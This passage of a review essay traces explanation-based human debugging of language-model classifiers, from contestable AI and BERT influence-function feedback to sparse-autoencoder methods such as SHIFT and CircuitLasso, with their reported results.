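Little may be at stake if an email program misfiles newsletters, but concealment would be much harder to defend in a system that decides on loans or medical treatment. The evidence for concealment has also weakened since 2021, because the textbook experiments found no loss of trust from giving feedback. Inferring feedback from behaviour raises a similar concern about openness. Honeycutt and colleagues warn that it can gradually narrow what a system shows people without their knowing.

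### From correcting a model to contesting a decision

Toni's later work gives a larger role to the people affected by a system's decisions. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with Toni as last author, argues that people should be able to challenge an AI system and have it corrected when the challenge succeeds. It draws on the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, and on the OECD's principles for AI.

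A challenge can concern one output, the reasoning behind that output, or the model as a whole. In the paper's example, a bank's system grants loans only to people in continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant rejected because of parental leave could challenge the system's reasoning in that case, while a regulator could challenge the rule itself. The bank might then add an exception for parental leave.

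Toni (2024) presented a similar case as a conversation in a June talk, *Interactive Explanations for Contestable AI*. A mortgage applicant asks why her application failed and learns that it would have succeeded without a career break. She replies that her breaks were maternity leave and asks whether the system is biased. Many explanation methods stop at the first answer, but Toni wants the machine to respond to the reply as well. She proposes using computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments for and against them so that a program can work out which claims stand.

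Toni's slides include the surgeon and nurse experiment under the heading "Contesting Biases with FIND". Leofante and colleagues cite FIND and the survey, and describe FIND as an example of contesting a full model. Yet they call contestation "in general, different from explanation-based model debugging", because they associate debugging with training and contestation with the period afterwards. The survey doesn't make this distinction, since its EBHD can continue after release. Neither text traces the idea of contestability to the debugging papers, so the citations show that Toni reused the method but don't show that one idea grew out of the other.

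Debugging and contestation both need explanations that accurately reflect the model and a way to act on objections. They differ more clearly in who has standing to object than in timing. Debugging aims to repair the model for everyone, and developers can consult whoever is most useful. The crowd workers who judged FIND's word clouds had no decision about themselves to dispute, and nobody owed them a reply. A loan applicant does have a decision to dispute, and a successful challenge might change that decision without changing the model.

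The survey's advice on reliability therefore does not apply directly to an applicant who has been refused. A majority vote is a sensible way to judge a word cloud, but the applicant may be right about her own employment history even if everyone else would accept the refusal. She also has an interest in the result, so someone or something must weigh her reasons before acting on them. She must also know that the explanation is about the system that refused her, which rules out the concealment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggested for collecting feedback.

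## Does the approach carry over to larger language models?

By 2021, researchers had shown that people could repair small text classifiers whose faults lay in particular words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ended their survey with a list of problems to solve before this approach could be used more widely. Many experiments had involved obvious artifacts, and they worried that people might find rarer faults only after reading many local explanations.

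Removing something a model has learned is easier than teaching it something new. A person can reject a feature with one answer, but Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni left open how people could add knowledge to a network whose parameters they cannot understand. No study had measured all the resources debugging needs, including those for generating explanations, people's time and updating the model. Researchers also had no shared benchmark for comparing methods. In their survey, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no wide use of explanation-based human debugging in real applications, and suggested building it into existing tools for inspecting language models.

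### A test on BERT

The Imperial group had already tried one larger model, BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. For HILDIF, Zylberajch and colleagues used it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained to do this on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, tend to predict that the second sentence follows whenever it reuses words from the first. Such a model would predict that "The judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "The lawyer thanked the judge".

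A test set called HANS tests for three of these shortcuts. The example about the judge shows lexical overlap. In a subsequence case, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, as when "The teacher slept" comes from "The student near the teacher slept". In a constituent case, the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as when "The student slept" comes from "If the student slept, the teacher left". No single word causes these errors, so highlighting words would not help people much.

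Zylberajch and colleagues used training examples as explanations instead, and found them with influence functions. An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Let L(z) be the model's loss on an example z, which measures how wrong it is, and let ∇L(z) be the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. Giving z a small extra weight ε changes the loss on another example x by about

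−ε ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If this number is strongly negative, more training on z should reduce the error on x. H is far too large to compute for BERT, so the researchers used a fast approximation. Scoring 5,000 training examples still took about seven minutes per case on one graphics processor.

The researchers started from five cases in the validation data and retrieved the 10 or 20 most helpful training examples for each. One expert rated each example from 1 (very different from the case) to 5 (very similar), where "similar" meant that both could lead the model to use the same shortcut. A program then made ten variants of the example for each point of its rating, so an example rated 3 produced 30 variants. It made them by swapping in synonyms or by translating the example into another language and back. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on the variants.

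The table gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where the right answer is "does not follow", with 20 training examples per case. Guessing would score 50%.

| Fine-tuning | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.3% | 5.7% |
| Random cases, no ratings | 2.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Random cases, expert ratings | 2.1% | 4.2% | 19.2% |
| Chosen cases, no ratings | 3.8% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
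| Chosen cases, expert ratings | 20.8% | 18.8% | 41.6% |

With the best setting, accuracy on pairs where the second sentence does follow from the first fell from 99.6% to 92.7% for lexical overlap and from 99.0% to 90.8% for constituents. But average accuracy over all of HANS rose from about 51% to 61%.

The ratings mattered only when the researchers had hand-picked the five cases for containing a known shortcut. With random cases, most of the retrieved examples involved several shortcuts or none, and the expert had little basis for comparing them. Much of the useful human knowledge therefore came from someone who already knew what was wrong with the model before anyone looked at an explanation. HILDIF shows that feedback can reduce a fault that text cleaning could not remove, but with one expert and one round of feedback, it is weak evidence about what other people would achieve.

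### Judging features from a sparse autoencoder

HILDIF avoided BERT's internal features, which are hard to interpret. FIND had run into a related difficulty even in small networks, where one feature could respond to both gender and occupation. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, of which only a few are active at once. If x is the list of numbers at some point inside the model, the autoencoder approximates it as

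x ≈ b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i for this input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the error of the approximation and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. People can often name what a feature responds to. Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, and gave the autoencoder at each point 32,768 features, 64 times as many as there were numbers in x.

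Their debugging method, SHIFT, closely resembles FIND. SHIFT starts from a classifier built on the language model and estimates how much the classifier's loss would change if each feature were set to zero. A person inspects only the features with large effects, looking at the texts that activate each one most and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. SHIFT then zeroes out the features the person considers irrelevant, and developers can retrain the classifier afterwards.

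Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on the biographies dataset from FIND's gender experiment, but made the problem harder. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels could not show whether the task was to predict profession or gender. Their larger concern was that when people train language models by approving or rejecting outputs, winning approval may coincide with behaving well throughout training, in which case the labels cannot distinguish the two.

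On a balanced test set, the original classifier's predictions matched people's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers inspected 67 features and disabled the 55 they judged irrelevant. Accuracy on profession then rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining on the same biased data raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as that of a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%).

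The experiment also included a comparison that FIND's lacked. The researchers used the gender labels of the balanced set to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, and disabled those instead of the features chosen by human judgement. Both selections gave 88.5% accuracy on profession, but accuracy for the worst-served group, such as male nurses, was 76.0% with human judgement and only 62.9% with the label-based selection. However, the people judging were the researchers themselves, who knew that gender was the problem, so it is uncertain whether crowd workers would have made the same choices.

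The autoencoder was essential. Marks and colleagues tried to judge the model's ordinary neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Disabling 55 neurons chosen with the help of the labels reached only 75.5%. Marks and colleagues name work by Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) on an image model as their inspiration, so SHIFT resembles FIND but does not derive from it.

### Bigger models and simpler methods

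Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biographies test on two versions of Google's open model Gemma-2, with two and nine billion parameters. They also proposed a cheaper way to find the features worth inspecting. Their method, CircuitLasso, takes the autoencoder features z from one layer and fits a weight for each by minimising

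prediction loss(y, wᵀz) + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Here y is the profession, and the penalty λ pushes most of the weights to zero. A person reads the features with the largest weights and picks out those related to gender. The method then sets those features to zero.

Two simpler methods served as comparisons. Concept bottleneck probing classifies a text only by how strongly the model's representation of it matches a set of concepts. Linear probing trains a classifier on a small number of autoencoder features. The table shows accuracy in classifying profession.

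| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |
| Linear probing | 84.0% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.7% |

The repair still works at nine billion parameters, but its advantage over the simpler methods shrinks. Retrained SHIFT beats concept bottleneck probing by almost ten points on Pythia-70M but by only 1.3 points on Gemma-2-9B, where it does slightly worse than probing for the worst-served group (90.3% against 91.5%). Retraining also matters much more on the larger models. On Gemma-2-2B, disabling features reduced the classifier's match with gender from 79.5% to 51.6% but did not make it much better at identifying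 professions, and most of the improvement came from retraining.

SHIFT selected 49 features on the smallest model and only 71 on the largest, an encouraging sign that larger models may not require much more human effort. On the largest model, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and SHIFT took 908. Neither runtime includes the time people spent interpreting features, so the total effort that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni asked about is still unknown.

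### Replacing the human judge

Reading features by hand is too slow for comparing many autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turns SHIFT into an automatic benchmark. In one version, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores each feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4, based on five texts that activate the feature and five words that the feature promotes. The model often missed real connections, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as a connection.

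They checked it against their own labels for 60 examples using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judges' κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, both of which indicate moderate agreement. For comparison, if two judges agree on 80% of features and would agree on 64% by chance, κ is 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44. The researchers had adjusted the instructions after looking at disagreements, so agreement on new features could be lower.

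In the other version, which needs no judge, a simple classifier learns to predict gender from the model's internal activity, and a program disables the features that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. This version takes seconds, and its scores for different autoencoders correlated strongly (r = 0.81) with scores that included the language model's judgements.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, used this faster version and got poor results. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that a repair achieves:

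S = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

Disabling 20 features in Pythia-70M gave a score of at most 0.066 for professors and nurses, and less for three other pairs of professions. By the same formula, Marks and colleagues' hand-picked features score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. But Marks and colleagues also disabled more features and used autoencoders at many points in the model, so the gap does not measure the value of human judgement. The type of autoencoder probably matters too. Gadgil and colleagues used an older design, and Karvonen and colleagues found that newer ones did clearly better on this task, so a single autoencoder could be enough.

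Gadgil and colleagues also found that autoencoders learn different features in each training run. They compared each feature with its closest match in other runs, on a scale where 1 means identical. For large single autoencoders, the average was 0.20 to 0.37, depending on the language model. People's verdicts on one set of features may therefore be of little use for the next, although combining eight smaller autoencoders raised the average to 0.58 to 0.75.

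Automatic judging makes debugging fast and repeatable. It also provides something like the benchmark that the survey found missing, although this one ranks autoencoders rather than ways of involving people. The version without a judge loses the main advantage of EBHD, because it needs labels for the fault and so cannot reveal one that nobody suspected. A language model needs to be told only what the classifier is for, and could in principle flag an unexpected feature. But what counts as fair evidence of someone's job depends partly on values, and a language model may share the biases of the model it is judging. None of these papers tests that risk. If human oversight is the goal, people would presumably still need to check at least a sample of the automatic verdicts.

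### How much does an explanation add?

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after debugging, so they attribute to the explanation any improvement that came from what the person already knew. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a decision in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. In their account of debugging, the decision is which corrected model to adopt, and the payoff is that model's accuracy on new data.

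They distinguish three quantities. The theoretic value is the most an ideal decision-maker could gain from all the available information, compared with knowing only the general odds. The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people's unaided decisions do not already capture. The behavioural value is people's actual average payoff with the explanation minus their average payoff without it.

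Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate, people who debug it without explanations raise it to 76%, and people with explanations raise it to 80%. A before-and-after test would show a gain of ten points, but the explanations added only four of them. FIND's experiments had no group that worked without explanations, so we can't calculate this figure from them. Smith-Renner and colleagues included such a group in their email experiments and found almost no difference in feedback quality.

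A control with meaningless explanations is also useful. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI system's help. Highlighting the words that influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the prediction, assuming that these two determine the explanation. By this reasoning, explanations help only because people cannot extract all the information themselves. But the assumption is doubtful for debugging, because two networks can give the same prediction for different internal reasons. Even an ideal decision-maker could therefore learn something new about a network from an account of its features.

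Their own test with sparse autoencoders was of this kind. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human judge and had to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. Showing the judge the single most important feature did not improve its accuracy, and showing it five improved accuracy by four percentage points. Three features already contained nearly all the useful information, so the judge was using it poorly.

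The conclusion also depends on the choice of payoff. If the payoff counted only accuracy, FIND's repair of the biographies classifier would probably look like a small loss, because it slightly lowered macro F1 even though it narrowed the gender gap. A payoff that included fairness and the time people spend would suit debugging better, and Guo and colleagues' framework allows for one.

### General-purpose models

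SHIFT and CircuitLasso use language models, but they still repair a classifier with two possible answers. A person can decide whether a feature for female names is relevant to telling professors from nurses. In a general-purpose assistant, the same feature may be harmful when the assistant screens job applications and necessary when it translates a novel. The assistant has no fixed set of classes to judge the feature against, and disabling the feature everywhere could do more harm than good.

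The number of features was already an obstacle to using FIND on BERT, and it is far larger here. A single autoencoder on Pythia-70M has 32,768 features, so collecting ten answers per feature would require 327,680 answers. SHIFT avoids this by selecting the features that matter for one labelled task, but someone must specify the task first. Marks and colleagues also grouped text automatically into thousands of model behaviours and found the features behind each, but they call evaluating the results an open problem. People also can't examine any features that the autoencoder fails to capture.

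Many faults in these models also involve more than a misleading word. HILDIF had to deal with sentence structure, and an assistant can go wrong over a long chain of reasoning. Disabling features cannot supply a missing fact or step. An assistant can write explanations for any task, and people can reply in writing, but Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. Correcting such an explanation may leave the actual fault in place.
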